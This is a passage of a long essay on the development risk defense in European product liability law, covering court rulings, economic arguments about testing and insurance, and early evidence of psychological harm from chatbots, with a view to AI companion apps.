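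An insulation maker in 1965 would have struggled to find every electrician who worked near its products. A companion company has an account for each user and can message them within hours, so it could rarely claim that it was unable to reach them. It is unclear whether these rules cover apps, because the *Restatement (Third)* defines a product primarily as tangible personal property, and the company behind Character.AI disputed that its app was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

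## How European courts limited the defense, 1995 to 2017

Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive sets out the defense in a single sentence. It leaves open whose knowledge counts, how strong the evidence must be, and whether "the defect" means the danger in general or the flaw in the particular item that injured someone. Courts took up these questions slowly. In 1995, seven years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law, member states had very little case law under it, according to the European Commission's *COM(2000) 893* (2000). Nearly all the leading judgments since then have narrowed the defense.

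### Whose knowledge counts

When the governments adopted the directive, the United Kingdom declared that it understood the defense to mean that a producer would escape liability if no producer of that kind could have been expected to notice that the design was defective. Section 4(1)(e) of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 similarly requires the producer to show that the knowledge of the time was not such that "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to have discovered the defect. The directive does not mention other producers.

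If toxicologists had already found a pigment poisonous, a toy company might argue under the British wording that nobody expects toy makers to read toxicology, but that would not be a defense under the directive.

The European Commission raised six objections to the Act in April 1989. It dropped five over the next few years and took the last, on section 4(1)(e), to the European Court of Justice in September 1995. The Commission argued that Britain had converted strict liability into negligence, since a maker that took its industry's standard precautions could escape liability. The British government did not defend that result and agreed that a maker's own ignorance was irrelevant. It said that the section's wording referred to the knowledge one could objectively expect of that class of producer, and that section 1(1) already required judges to interpret the Act in line with the directive.

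In *Commission v United Kingdom*, decided in May 1997, the court rejected the complaint but accepted most of the Commission's reading of the directive. It held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whatever the industry's habits, and that the producer is presumed to have it. It found no breach because the Act could be read the same way. The Act put the burden of proof on the producer and did not restrict the knowledge that counted, and the Commission could not cite any British judgment that had misread it. Four years later, the lawyers in the English hepatitis C trial largely ignored section 4(1)(e) and argued from the directive.

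This rule is demanding for a small company, which must answer for risks that the best laboratory in the world could have identified. Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court on the case, thought that a producer could protect itself against foreseeable risks by doing more research or buying insurance. His answer makes sense if the aim is to decide who should pay, because a company can insure itself against harm that is not its fault.

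The court also gave makers some protection by requiring that the knowledge had been accessible when the maker put the product into circulation. The judges did not define "accessible" and said that national courts would have to resolve the difficulties as they arose.

### How much evidence makes a risk known

In his opinion of January 1997, Tesauro wrote that a risk is no longer unforeseeable once there is even "one isolated opinion" that the product may be dangerous, because an isolated opinion sometimes becomes the general view. By this reasoning, a maker cannot wait for a consensus or rely on the fact that most experts think the product is safe. Justice Burton quoted Tesauro's opinion at length in the hepatitis C case, *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others*.

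There is a good reason for this strict rule, because Article 7(e) depends on what people could have discovered, and scientists usually discover a danger because someone gave them a reason to look. The lawyer Simon Whittaker, whose 1985 article Burton discussed, gave the example of a drug that nobody could test for a certain effect because nobody had reason to suspect it. A published suspicion gives scientists a reason to look, even if most specialists think the suspicion is wrong.

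Taken literally, Tesauro's remark about isolated opinions could abolish the defense, because the scientific literature is so large that someone has probably speculated about almost every danger. A report of three malformed babies whose mothers all took a new sedative would help a researcher choose an experiment, but a comment that the drug might have unexpected effects in pregnancy would not. It seems sensible to count an isolated opinion only if it is specific enough for a competent researcher to know what to look for. Tesauro did not draw this line, and the European Court of Justice did not repeat his remark in its judgment. Burton treated the remark as good law, but the two sides in the case before him agreed on it, so he did not have to test it.

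Tesauro also defined accessible knowledge as all the information circulating in the scientific community, taking into account how far it could realistically have spread. He compared an American researcher who publishes in an international English-language journal with an academic in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because the Manchurian academic had found the defect.

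Burton found the example of the Manchurian journal puzzling. If Manchuria were famous for the product, perhaps a yogurt or a fabric, a company would have an obvious reason to check its journals. The example is also dated. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence*, an article by a law firm, points out that in 1997 a company had to visit a library that held the journal or order paper copies, whereas it can now find and translate a Chinese article in seconds. The legal test has therefore become stricter in practice, although its wording has not changed. A company could still complain that one warning is hard to notice among millions of articles, but Tesauro was concerned with whether information could reach a maker, and a lack of time to read it is a much weaker excuse.

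Burton suggested unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory as a different modern equivalent. Treating that research as inaccessible is fair to the company's rivals, who cannot read it. Letting the company itself use the same argument would be perverse, because it could then find a danger, hide the report and plead that the danger was scientifically unknown. Burton did not have to decide this point, but the better view is that a company's own files are accessible to it. A defendant could respond that, according to the European Court of Justice, Article 7(e) does not depend on what the particular producer knew. Even if that defense succeeded, the victim could still sue for negligence and use the hidden report as evidence, if they managed to obtain it.

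Makers have also tried to rely on the absence of accident reports. In the English case *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000), an elastic strap on a child's sleeping bag sprang back and its buckle hit a boy in the eye. Mothercare argued that nobody had recorded an accident of this kind when it sold the bag. The Court of Appeal rejected the defense because people could work out what a stretched strap might do without any advance in science.

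The French litigation over Mediator is a good test of how much evidence is enough to defeat the defense, because warnings about the drug accumulated over several years. The French company Servier sold Mediator (benfluorex) from 1976 until November 2009. It was meant for overweight people with diabetes, but many others took it to lose weight, and it damaged some patients' heart valves. A woman who developed valve disease sued, and Servier pleaded development risk. On 20 September 2017 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the Versailles appeal court's decision to reject the defense.

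The judges relied on a series of warnings. By 1997 regulators considered some related drugs dangerous, and the body converts those drugs and benfluorex into the same substance. The judges thought this similarity should have led Servier to investigate. Doctors then reported heart and lung disease in people who had taken benfluorex. The drug left the Swiss market in 1998 and the Spanish market in 2003, and Italy followed. The French authorities still allowed its sale for years afterwards, and Servier could argue that no single warning proved that Mediator damaged heart valves. But the court required only that the information available when Servier supplied the drug made the defect discoverable.

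The court held that, for a mass-produced product, the defense depends on the state of knowledge when the company marketed the batch that the patient received. Servier therefore had to rely on what was known between 2006 and 2009, when it supplied this patient's tablets, rather than in 1976, when the drug was launched.

### Known dangers in undetectable items

Sometimes people know that a few items in a thousand are dangerous but cannot tell which ones. The leading German case on this problem is *VI ZR 158/94* (1995), decided by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), the country's highest civil court. In 1990, a nine-year-old girl was fetching two refillable glass bottles of mineral water from her parents' cellar when one exploded. Splinters entered her left eye and reduced its vision to 60%.

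The bottler's workers inspected the bottles by eye several times, a machine shone light through the base and mouth, and a pressure chamber tested each bottle at 5 bar, a third more than the filled bottle would have to withstand. The plant handled about 15,000 bottles an hour. The girl's side argued that a chip about 4 mm wide had caused the explosion. The lower court thought the cause was a hairline crack, which no inspection could reliably find, and accepted the development risk defense.

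The Federal Court of Justice reversed this on 9 May 1995. If the cause was a chip, the defense failed because a chip is easy to see. If it was a crack, the defense still failed, because it covers only cases where nobody could yet have recognized the product's potential danger. People had long known that refilled bottles of fizzy water can explode, so it did not matter that the bottler could not find this particular crack. The court added that the defense applies only to dangers in a product's design, not to manufacturing defects.

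The same judgment shows the difference between strict liability and negligence. The girl won her claim for financial losses under the product liability statute without any inquiry into the bottler's care. At that time, German law allowed damages for pain and suffering only if the defendant was at fault, so the court sent that part of the case back for more evidence. Its questions included whether a test pressure of 5 bar was enough, and it doubted that inspectors checking four bottles a second each could notice a small chip. If the cause turned out to be an invisible crack and the pressure test was adequate, she would receive no damages for pain and suffering.

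Austria's Supreme Court took the same approach in OGH (1997), a case about a screw cap that flew off a mineral water bottle. It held that strict liability did not depend on whether the maker could have avoided the flaw or discovered it in time. It repeated this in October 2001 in a case about another bottle, which had exploded.

A court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion on 3 February 1999, in *Scholten v Sanquin*. A patient had received HIV-contaminated blood during heart surgery. The donor had probably caught the virus shortly before donating, in the "window period" when an infection is too recent for a test to detect. The Dutch blood service screened its donations and estimated the remaining risk at one in a million. The judges held that the blood was defective, because the public did not generally know of this risk and was entitled to expect blood without HIV. According to BIICL's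 *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, a case summary by a British legal research institute, they nevertheless accepted the development risk defense, so the patient lost. In their view, the defense covered known but unavoidable risks, and nobody could have detected the virus in that donation.

Two years later, Burton had to decide almost the same question in London. The claimants in the hepatitis C case had received blood after 1 March 1988, when the Consumer Protection Act came into force. Specialists believed that 1% to 3% of donated blood in Britain carried the infection, and routine screening did not begin until September 1991. The National Blood Authority accepted that it had known of the risk, but argued that the defense should apply because no accessible knowledge would have enabled it to find the infection in a particular bag.

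Burton thought that neither side could win on the text alone. The Authority noted that another exemption, Article 7(b), uses "defect" for a flaw in the particular item, and said that Article 7(e) should have referred to the "risk" of a defect if it meant the danger in general. The claimants replied that the Authority was adding the words "in the product in question" to Article 7(e). They added that the article refers to knowledge that would enable the defect "to be discovered", without specifying by whom or in which item.

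Burton therefore considered the exemption's purpose. In the drafting papers, opponents of liability for development risks worried about "unforeseeable risks" and the cost of insuring them, and the Commission wrote about the consumer bearing "the risk of the unknown". Nobody seemed to have argued for protecting producers from familiar risks that were hard to detect. Burton concluded that once a risk is known, or should be known from accessible information, the producer supplies the product at its own risk. The blood service had no choice about supplying hospitals, but this did not matter because it could have insured itself or otherwise accepted responsibility for the injuries. A known risk could still affect whether a product was defective, but only if the public knew about it and accepted it, as people do with alcohol. In this case, doctors had known about hepatitis in blood but had rarely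 told their patients.

The English and Dutch courts agreed that patients were entitled to expect clean blood and that careful testing did not make infected blood any less defective. The Dutch service was arguably the more sympathetic defendant, since its risk was thousands of times smaller and it already screened for the virus. The claimants in London argued that Britain should have started screening by January 1990, soon after Japan. But under Burton's rule, none of this was relevant to the defense.

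The Dutch reading is natural and somewhat fair, because the blood service could have done nothing more except stop supplying blood. But it would excuse every manufacturing flaw that escapes the best available inspection. The German bottler would have won, and victims of manufacturing defects, who have the clearest case for strict liability, would often have to rely on negligence. BIICL's editors think the Amsterdam court was wrong to dismiss the claim. Burton noted that it was unclear whether anyone had put the argument about known risks to the Dutch judges. Their decision also came from a court of first instance, so it has much less authority than the German one.

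In August 2000 the Federal Court of Australia reached a similar result to the Dutch court when it upheld the dismissal of a claim over oysters that carried hepatitis A. Everyone agreed that oysters could carry the virus, but nobody could have detected it in the ones the claimant ate. Australian law has a defense much like Article 7(e), except that it refers to discovering "that defect" in the goods that caused the loss. Burton thought this wording made the seller's argument easier. An English judge had already rejected that argument in 2000 in *Richardson v LRC Products*, a case about a broken condom. The claim failed for other reasons, but he remarked that the defense does not protect a producer merely because no test can reveal a known kind of defect every time.

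Burton and the German court disagreed on one point, whether a manufacturing defect can ever be a development risk. The German court held that it cannot, while Burton thought that it could until information about the problem became accessible. If a new coating made one bottle in ten thousand shatter through a chemical process that no scientist had described, Burton would let the bottler use the defense until that information became accessible, and would hold it liable for every bottle it sold from then on. The German court would hold it liable from the start. Burton's view follows more directly from the purpose of the defense, since the defect that injured the first victim was undiscoverable.

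The European Court of Justice has not ruled directly on known but undetectable dangers. But in *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a few weeks after Burton's judgment, it gave general support to reading the exemptions narrowly. In November 1990 a Danish hospital was preparing a kidney that Henning Veedfald's brother had donated to him. A defective flushing fluid blocked an artery and made the kidney unusable. According to the judgment, another hospital's dispensary had made the fluid, and the same local authority owned both hospitals. The authority said that it had never put the fluid into circulation and had not made it for profit.

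The court rejected both arguments in May 2001. It held that the list of exemptions in the directive is complete and that courts must interpret it strictly. Although *Veedfald* was not about development risk, it means that courts cannot add exemptions for producers that are useful, publicly funded or careful. Strict interpretation also favors Burton's reading over the Dutch one wherever the wording of Article 7(e) allows both.

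### How general the knowledge can be

If knowing the type of danger is enough to rule out the defense, its scope depends heavily on how broadly a court describes that type. In June 2009 the German Federal Court of Justice applied its rule to a design defect. A car's side airbags had gone off when it ran over potholes, and the driver blamed them for a stroke. The court held that the maker could not rely on the defense if anyone could have recognized the general risk of malfunction that came with the chosen design, even if the specific fault was undetectable. This extended the reasoning in the bottle case from a flaw in one item to a system that might malfunction in rare circumstances.

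The courts have not set out a general test for how specific knowledge of a risk must be to defeat the defense. If it were enough to know that medicines can have unexpected side effects, no drug company could ever use the defense. The knowledge that defeated it has always been much more specific, such as that blood could transmit hepatitis, refillable bottles could explode or airbags could go off at the wrong moment. The knowledge in *Mediator* was probably the least specific, because the early warnings came partly from other drugs. Even there, the French judges could point to a shared breakdown product and a particular kind of harm, so Servier had a specific risk to look for.

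Whether thalidomide was a development risk depends on how broadly a court describes the danger. The rubella findings of 1941 had already revealed that anything reaching the fetus may harm it, but nobody knew until 1961 that this sedative stops limbs from growing. The broader description is of little use to a researcher, though it was probably enough to suggest testing the drug on pregnant animals before promoting it to pregnant women. A court today would therefore have good grounds for rejecting the defense without adopting a rule that covers every unknown side effect.

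### How often the defense has succeeded

*Scholten* remains the best-known case in which a producer won with the defense under the 1985 directive. Few European courts had examined the defense in any detail before 2001, according to *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*. Burton knew of only two earlier English decisions under the Consumer Protection Act, and the defense did not save the producer in either.

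Even where the directive did not yet apply, a court could hold a maker liable for a virus that scientists had not identified when the product was sold. *Hepatitis and Development Risks* (Salvador Coderch, Seuba et al., 2000) reports that the Spanish Supreme Court ordered a laboratory to pay 300,506 euros in October 1999. The laboratory had sold the infected blood in 1986, two years before researchers identified hepatitis C and eight years before Spain adopted the directive.

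Reported judgments are a poor guide to how often the defense matters, however. In a 2006 reply to a consultation, the employers' federation BusinessEurope warned against drawing conclusions from success rates, because companies usually settle strong claims and only the weaker ones go to trial. The defense can also have effects that don't appear in law reports. If a danger was undiscoverable, a lawyer may advise the victim not to sue, and some companies may settle for less by threatening to use the defense.

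Critics nevertheless argue that the courts have made the defense nearly useless. The governments that insisted on Article 7(e) wanted to protect careful companies that develop new products. The National Blood Authority argued similarly in 2001 that the exemption was meant for producers who had not been negligent. If one isolated opinion is enough to make a risk known, and a company must prove that no accessible science anywhere in the world revealed the risk, it is hard to see how any company could succeed. Simon Pearl concluded in the *Solicitors Journal* in May 2001 that manufacturers would find it harder to escape liability by showing that they had done all that anyone could reasonably expect.

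Before 2001 some academics worried that the directive was too lenient on manufacturers. Jane Stapleton, a leading scholar of product liability, argued in 1994 that it rarely held them to more than a negligence standard, partly because of this defense. Burton thought his judgment had proved her too pessimistic. She would have been largely right if the Dutch reading had prevailed.

The leading judgments still leave the defense available to a maker when nobody had reason to suspect the danger, so the complaint that the defense is now empty goes too far. Hepatitis in blood, exploding bottles and the heart damage from Mediator were all dangers that someone had already recognized when the product went on sale, so these cases show only that the defense does not cover known risks. That matches what its supporters asked for in the 1970s and 1980s, when they complained about having to insure against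 the unknown. The real test would be a claim by the first patients injured by a drug that nobody had reason to suspect.

The criticism is stronger on the question of proof. None of these courts had to decide how a company can prove that nobody anywhere could have discovered a defect. The company would probably need experts to search the literature and explain why no available test would have revealed the danger. Online databases make a search that finds nothing more convincing, but they also make it much easier for the claimant's experts to find an article the company missed.

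## The economic arguments for and against the defense, 1983 to today

In 1983, a year after *Beshada*, two American law professors published opposing views on liability for hidden dangers. John Wade, whose test the New Jersey judges had used, argued against treating makers as if they had known things that could not be known before they marketed a product. Joseph Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, argued for strict liability for dangers that come from a product's design or nature. Economists have since asked what each rule would lead companies to do and who would bear the losses.

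Both sides had already made their main claims in the debates over the European directive and the asbestos cases. Supporters of the defense said liability for unknowable dangers would only deter useful products, while opponents said such liability would encourage research and spread losses. Economists also point out that liability makes prices reflect the harm products cause.

### When a test exists

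Suppose a company is about to launch a product that has a 10% chance of containing a hidden defect, which would cause 100 million euros of harm. A test that costs 2 million always finds the defect, and a redesign that costs 5 million removes it. The company cannot do the redesign without the test, because it would not know what to change.

Without the test, the average harm is 10% of 100 million, or 10 million. With the test, the company spends 2 million and has a 10% chance of spending another 5 million, or 2.5 million on average. Testing therefore saves 7.5 million.

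On these figures, a company that is strictly liable without the defense pays 10 million on average if it does not test and 2.5 million if it does, so it tests. Formal economic work, notably Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), has found that strict liability leads a company to look for risks as hard as it should. No court has to decide whether the test was worth running, because the company makes that decision itself, with its own money at stake.

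If the law excuses any company that did not know of the defect, a company that does not test pays nothing. A company that tests spends 2 million, and if it finds the defect it must also redesign the product or pay for the harm, which brings its average cost to 2.5 million. Testing gains the company nothing, so it does not test, and its customers bear the 10 million.

The European defense is stricter than this, because the European Court of Justice held in 1997 that a producer's own ignorance is irrelevant. If an accessible test would have found the defect, the company loses the defense and again compares 10 million with 2.5 million. In this example, the defense does not weaken the incentive to test if courts apply it correctly. Even if the company thought it might wrongly persuade a court that no test existed, it would still test unless it put its chance of success above 75%. But if the harm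 were 30 million instead of 100 million, an untested product would cost the company only 3 million on average, and a chance of just over one in six of wrongly persuading the court would make testing unprofitable.

### When no test exists

If nobody has invented a test, the liable company expects to pay 10 million euros whatever precautions it takes. Supporters of the defense are right that liability cannot make this product safer, but it can still change the price and the decision to launch. With a million buyers, the company would have to add 10 euros to the price. If buyers value the product at 15 million more than it costs to make, the company can cover the 10 million and still launch. If they value it at only 6 million more, the company will keep it off the market, which is the better outcome because launching would cause 10 million of harm for 6 million of benefit. With the defense,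 the company would launch in both cases, and in the second its customers would be 4 million worse off in total, even if it sold the product at cost.

The case for the defense is stronger when a company cannot collect the full value of what it creates. If a product is worth 12 million more than it costs to make, but rivals copy it so quickly that the company earns only 6 million, society would gain from the launch. But a company that expected to pay 10 million in damages would not go ahead. This is an economic version of the California court's concern about new drugs in *Brown*. The argument is strongest for discoveries that benefit many people who never pay the inventor.

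The case is harder when no test exists but research might produce one. Suppose a research program costs 3 million and has an even chance of producing the 2 million test. Without the defense, a liable company that did the research would spend 3 million on it, then expect to pay 2.5 million if it succeeded and 10 million if it failed. The average total is 9.25 million, which is less than the 10 million it would expect to pay otherwise, so it would do the research. Under the European defense, the company could launch at once and pay nothing, because the defect is undiscoverable until someone invents the test. Research would cost the company 3 million, and it would lose the defense if the research succeeded.

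The defense can weaken the incentive to discover new dangers even when it preserves the incentive to use existing tests. Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues supported the defense overall in *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, a 2004 study for the European Commission, but warned that in some crucial cases it could fail to give producers enough reason to advance knowledge about safety. This matters for companion apps because nobody can know how two years of daily use affects people until someone studies them for two years. Removing the defense would not fully solve the problem, because rivals benefit from published research and each company may wait for another to pay for it.

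### Judging a product by later knowledge

Courts can also consider later knowledge without making companies pay for every injury. In *Four Tests for Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Klevorick (1985) separated two choices that lawyers often treat as one. A court can weigh the costs and benefits of a precaution itself, or it can ask which side was better placed to weigh them. In either case, it can use what people knew when the company acted or what they know at trial.

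*Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines the incentives created when courts judge a design using information from years of use, as they did in the asbestos cases. In the example above, a court with that information would compare a 5 million redesign with 100 million of harm and find the original design unreasonable, and the company would have to pay even if no test had existed.

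If the redesign had cost 150 million, however, the same court might find the design reasonable and not hold the company liable, unless it faulted the company for a missing warning. Judging by hindsight therefore makes companies pay for harm from dangers that they could have removed cheaply if they had known about them. Users would still bear the losses from dangers that were too expensive to remove, and the product's price would not reflect those losses.

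### Prices, compensation and legal costs

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, explain what it means for a price to reflect harm. Their example is a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. If the maker is not liable and buyers think the harm is only 75 cents, someone who values the widget at $10.85 will buy it, although its true cost is $11. If the maker is liable, it charges $11 and that person does not buy.

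Lawsuits also raise the price. If each side's legal costs come to 40 cents per widget, buyers in effect pay $11.80, and someone who values the widget at $11.50 doesn't buy it, though they would have at $11 without the legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that liability distorts purchases more than it corrects them unless buyers underestimate the risk by more than half or overestimate it by more than 100%. They think errors this large are unlikely for most widely sold products.

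Undiscoverable dangers are an exception, because buyers can't account for them except by being generally wary of new products. Buyers therefore underestimate the risk by nearly 100%, so a price signal would be useful by Polinsky and Shavell's own calculation. But the company doesn't know the size of the danger either, so unlike the widget maker, it could only guess how much to add to the price.

The argument for spreading losses holds even if liability changes no one's behavior. If the defect in the example injures 1,000 people, they lose an average of 100,000 euros each, but a million buyers could cover the whole loss for 100 euros each. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) concluded that strict liability and negligence both encourage care but divide the risk differently, and that insurance narrows the difference.

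Polinsky and Shavell argue that many victims already have insurance, which pays the most urgent bills. They calculate that for a person with $200,000 who faces a $100,000 loss, the first $60,000 of cover is worth 147% more than a fair premium, while the remaining $40,000, received through a lawsuit, is worth only 25% more. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. One American survey found that victims received 46 cents of every dollar defendants paid.

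Polinsky and Shavell's most controversial argument is that buyers would not choose to insure against pain and suffering, because anguish does not usually increase a person's need for money. A law that adds the cost of this cover to the price would therefore make buyers worse off. They cite other scholars who think people do want such cover. For psychological harm, the argument would apply to the distress itself but not to the cost of treatment or lost earnings. Polinsky and Shavell also leave fairness out of their calculation, which therefore excludes the Pearson commission's main reason for rejecting the defense, that it is unjust to leave an injured person with nothing.

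### What insurers will cover

The worked example illustrates the pricing problem that industry raised before 1985. If the chance of a defect could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the expected loss would range from 1 million to 30 million, and a cautious insurer would base its premium on the higher figure.

European experience before 2004 was less alarming than this reasoning suggests. Alaimo and colleagues found that insurers did not charge different rates in countries with different versions of the defense. Insurers asked companies about their exports to North America, but not about exports to European countries where producers were liable for development risks. Of the producers who replied, 94% took no special measures when selling in those countries. Alaimo and colleagues nevertheless predicted that removing the defense everywhere would raise premiums in some industries, and that companies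 in the riskiest ones would be unable to get cover. This prediction is compatible with the earlier findings because Finland and Luxembourg, the only member states without any defense at the time, were small markets where companies may have accepted the risk.

Insurers have been more cautious about AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. By contrast, in spring 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for businesses that face claims because an AI tool performed badly. Armilla first assesses the tool, and the policy pays if performance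 later falls short of that assessment. This covers measurable failures, but a companion app may harm someone while working as its maker intended.

The insurance exclusions for AI are evidence that its risks are hard to price, but they give little support to the defense. They apply to known dangers as well as unknown ones, so a company may lack insurance even where the defense could not protect it. The gap in cover may also be temporary, since insurers excluded many cyberattack losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them.

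### Evidence on safety and innovation

Polinsky and Shavell review studies of three industries and find that the rise in American product liability lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s had no measurable effect on safety. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. A statistical analysis of motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 also found essentially no benefit from liability. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed the same, but its price rose twentyfold and more than a million fewer preschool children received it. This resembles the example without a test, in which only price and sales can change.

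Polinsky and Shavell point out that these results come from industries with strong regulators and well-informed buyers. They accept that market pressure works less well when a harm is hard to trace or appears many years later. Psychological harm from a companion app is often hard to trace, and makers of these apps have not had to run anything like the clinical trials the FDA requires for drugs. Liability may therefore do more to make these apps safe than it did for aircraft, although no study has tested this.

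The study by Alaimo and colleagues is the most direct evidence on the European defense. The team, from the Fondazione Rosselli research institute in Turin, sent questionnaires to 291 companies, associations, insurers, governments and experts and received 89 replies. Only 24 of the 162 companies and producer associations replied. The researchers also interviewed 75 people by telephone and held two workshops. They acknowledged that they had too few responses for proper statistical estimates.

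On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), producers gave an average of 1.30 to the statement that removing the defense would prevent innovation, and consumer groups gave −0.64. The researchers concluded that the defense protects innovation. They theorized that without it, companies would make more small improvements to existing products but launch fewer radically new ones. They recommended keeping the defense and suggested compensation funds for victims.

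Their own observations give this conclusion little support. They found no evidence that the absence of the defense had significantly hindered innovation in any country or industry. Finland did not allow the defense for any product, yet it ranked well above the European average on most measures of innovation in 2002. The researchers noted that Finnish companies may have benefited from the defense in the countries they exported to, so the comparison is inconclusive. In *The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, presented at a workshop, team members Calderini and Cantamessa also said that courts seemed to read the defense so narrowly that it had little practical value for producers. If so, removing it should not deter much innovation, unless companies greatly overestimate the protection it gives them.

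American studies have better data but concern liability in general. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending in the 1980s. At the average level of liability, these costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, they reduced innovation. One explanation is that companies do more research to make their products safer, until the costs become too heavy. But the study compared different companies in one period, so the result may partly reflect that companies with ambitious research also make riskier products and pay more for insurance.

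*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to launch a new product of the same type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. The company's other product types were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and its applications recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. This suggests that the lawsuits temporarily delayed new products of the disputed type.

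They also found that the number of lawsuits depended significantly on whether information about injuries was public. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA kept reports on about 100 types of device in an undisclosed database, and the researchers used this difference to measure the effect. Companion makers hold most of the evidence about their own users, so they may face fewer claims than the harm would justify, which would weaken any incentive liability provides.

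Studies of the European software industry are less informative. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, links legal uncertainty to lower output in software and AI. But it uses broad indices of the legal risks that businesses perceive, so it cannot isolate the effect of the development risk defense. The American studies have a similar limit, because most American courts do not hold makers liable for undiscoverable dangers. These studies show how companies respond to liability in general. Companies could respond more negatively to liability for undiscoverable dangers, because they cannot reduce its cost through research.

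### Companies that cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the company can pay. Suppose the company in the first example has only 5 million euros. If the defect causes 100 million of harm, the company loses its 5 million and the victims get no compensation for the other 95 million. The company's expected loss if it does not test is 10% of 5 million, or 500,000, far less than the 2.5 million that testing costs on average, so it will not test even if the law removes the defense. In this example, liability gives a company a reason to test only if it has at least 25 million to lose. A poorer company that skips testing can also undercut a careful rival, because it has no testing costs to recover.

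Shavell (2008) calls this the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents*. Compulsory insurance could reduce it, since an insurer that would have to pay the 100 million might insist on the test. But insurers would have to be willing to cover the risk, and their recent exclusions for AI make that less certain.

When a company goes bankrupt, people injured by its products may sue its suppliers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for the implants. The lawsuits alarmed other suppliers, and a growing number of them stopped selling materials for implants of any kind, because implants were a small part of their business and the profit did not justify the risk.

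The researchers compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants, which were the subject of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of materials was at least part of the cause. Patenting of the polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. The researchers put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the cost of injuries those devices might have caused.

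The withdrawal of implant suppliers is the clearest evidence that liability can suppress useful products, but a development risk defense for implant makers would have addressed only part of the problem. Suppliers withdrew because they faced claims that a bankrupt customer could not pay. Galasso and Luo think the same could happen in AI, where many small companies may depend on a few large suppliers. A small companion app often runs on a much larger company's language model, and if the app's maker fails, an injured user has an obvious reason to sue the larger company. A model company that earns little from companion apps might refuse to supply them, which would protect some users and deprive others of something they value.

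In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually over the next four to five years. A similar exemption would be harder to justify for suppliers of language models, because the model generates the replies that may harm the user.

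## Early warnings of psychological harm from chatbots, 1966 to 2024

Whether the danger from companion apps was ever undiscoverable depends on what people had recorded about chatbots and mental health, and when. The evidence from before 2025 varies in weight. Some of it is speculation about harms nobody had yet observed. Case reports describe what happened to one person but rarely establish why. Qualitative studies identify patterns in people's accounts but don't measure how common they are. Surveys count answers, but the results depend on who replies. Company admissions may add little to science, but they make it hard for those companies to claim they didn't know about a risk. Advocate General Tesauro thought that one isolated opinion could make a risk known, so even weak evidence matters if it is specific enough for a researcher to know what to look for.

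### ELIZA and the habit of treating computers as people

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the first well-known chatbot in the mid-1960s. The program, described in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), searched each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the words by a fixed rule. It could turn any sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been", whatever the rest of the sentence meant. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its main script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist who asks a patient to talk about boats seems to have a reason for asking, rather than to know nothing about boats.

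Some people who used ELIZA were hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger" in how easily the program created an illusion of understanding, but he worried that people would trust computers' judgment, not that they would become ill.

In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled his surprise at how quickly and deeply people became "emotionally involved with the machine" when they used his chatbot ELIZA (quoted in Krook, 2025, *Manipulation and the AI Act*). His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He also wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". By this he meant the belief that the program understood them, not psychosis, and he did not report that anyone suffered lasting harm.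 His accounts are case reports, and he had become a critic of his own field by the time he wrote the book. Some psychiatrists were more hopeful. In 1966, Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

Controlled experiments followed in the 1990s. Clifford Nass of Stanford University and his colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when that computer asked for them than when a different one did, as if they were being polite. In an experiment by Youngme Moon, people revealed more about themselves when the computer first offered some information about itself. Nass and Moon reviewed this work in 2000. The sessions were short and nobody came to harm, so the experiments are not evidence of dependence. But they showed that a program can prompt social behavior in people who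 know it is a machine. A maker could not later claim to be surprised that users grew attached to a chatbot with a name, a face and a life story.

### Warnings about language models

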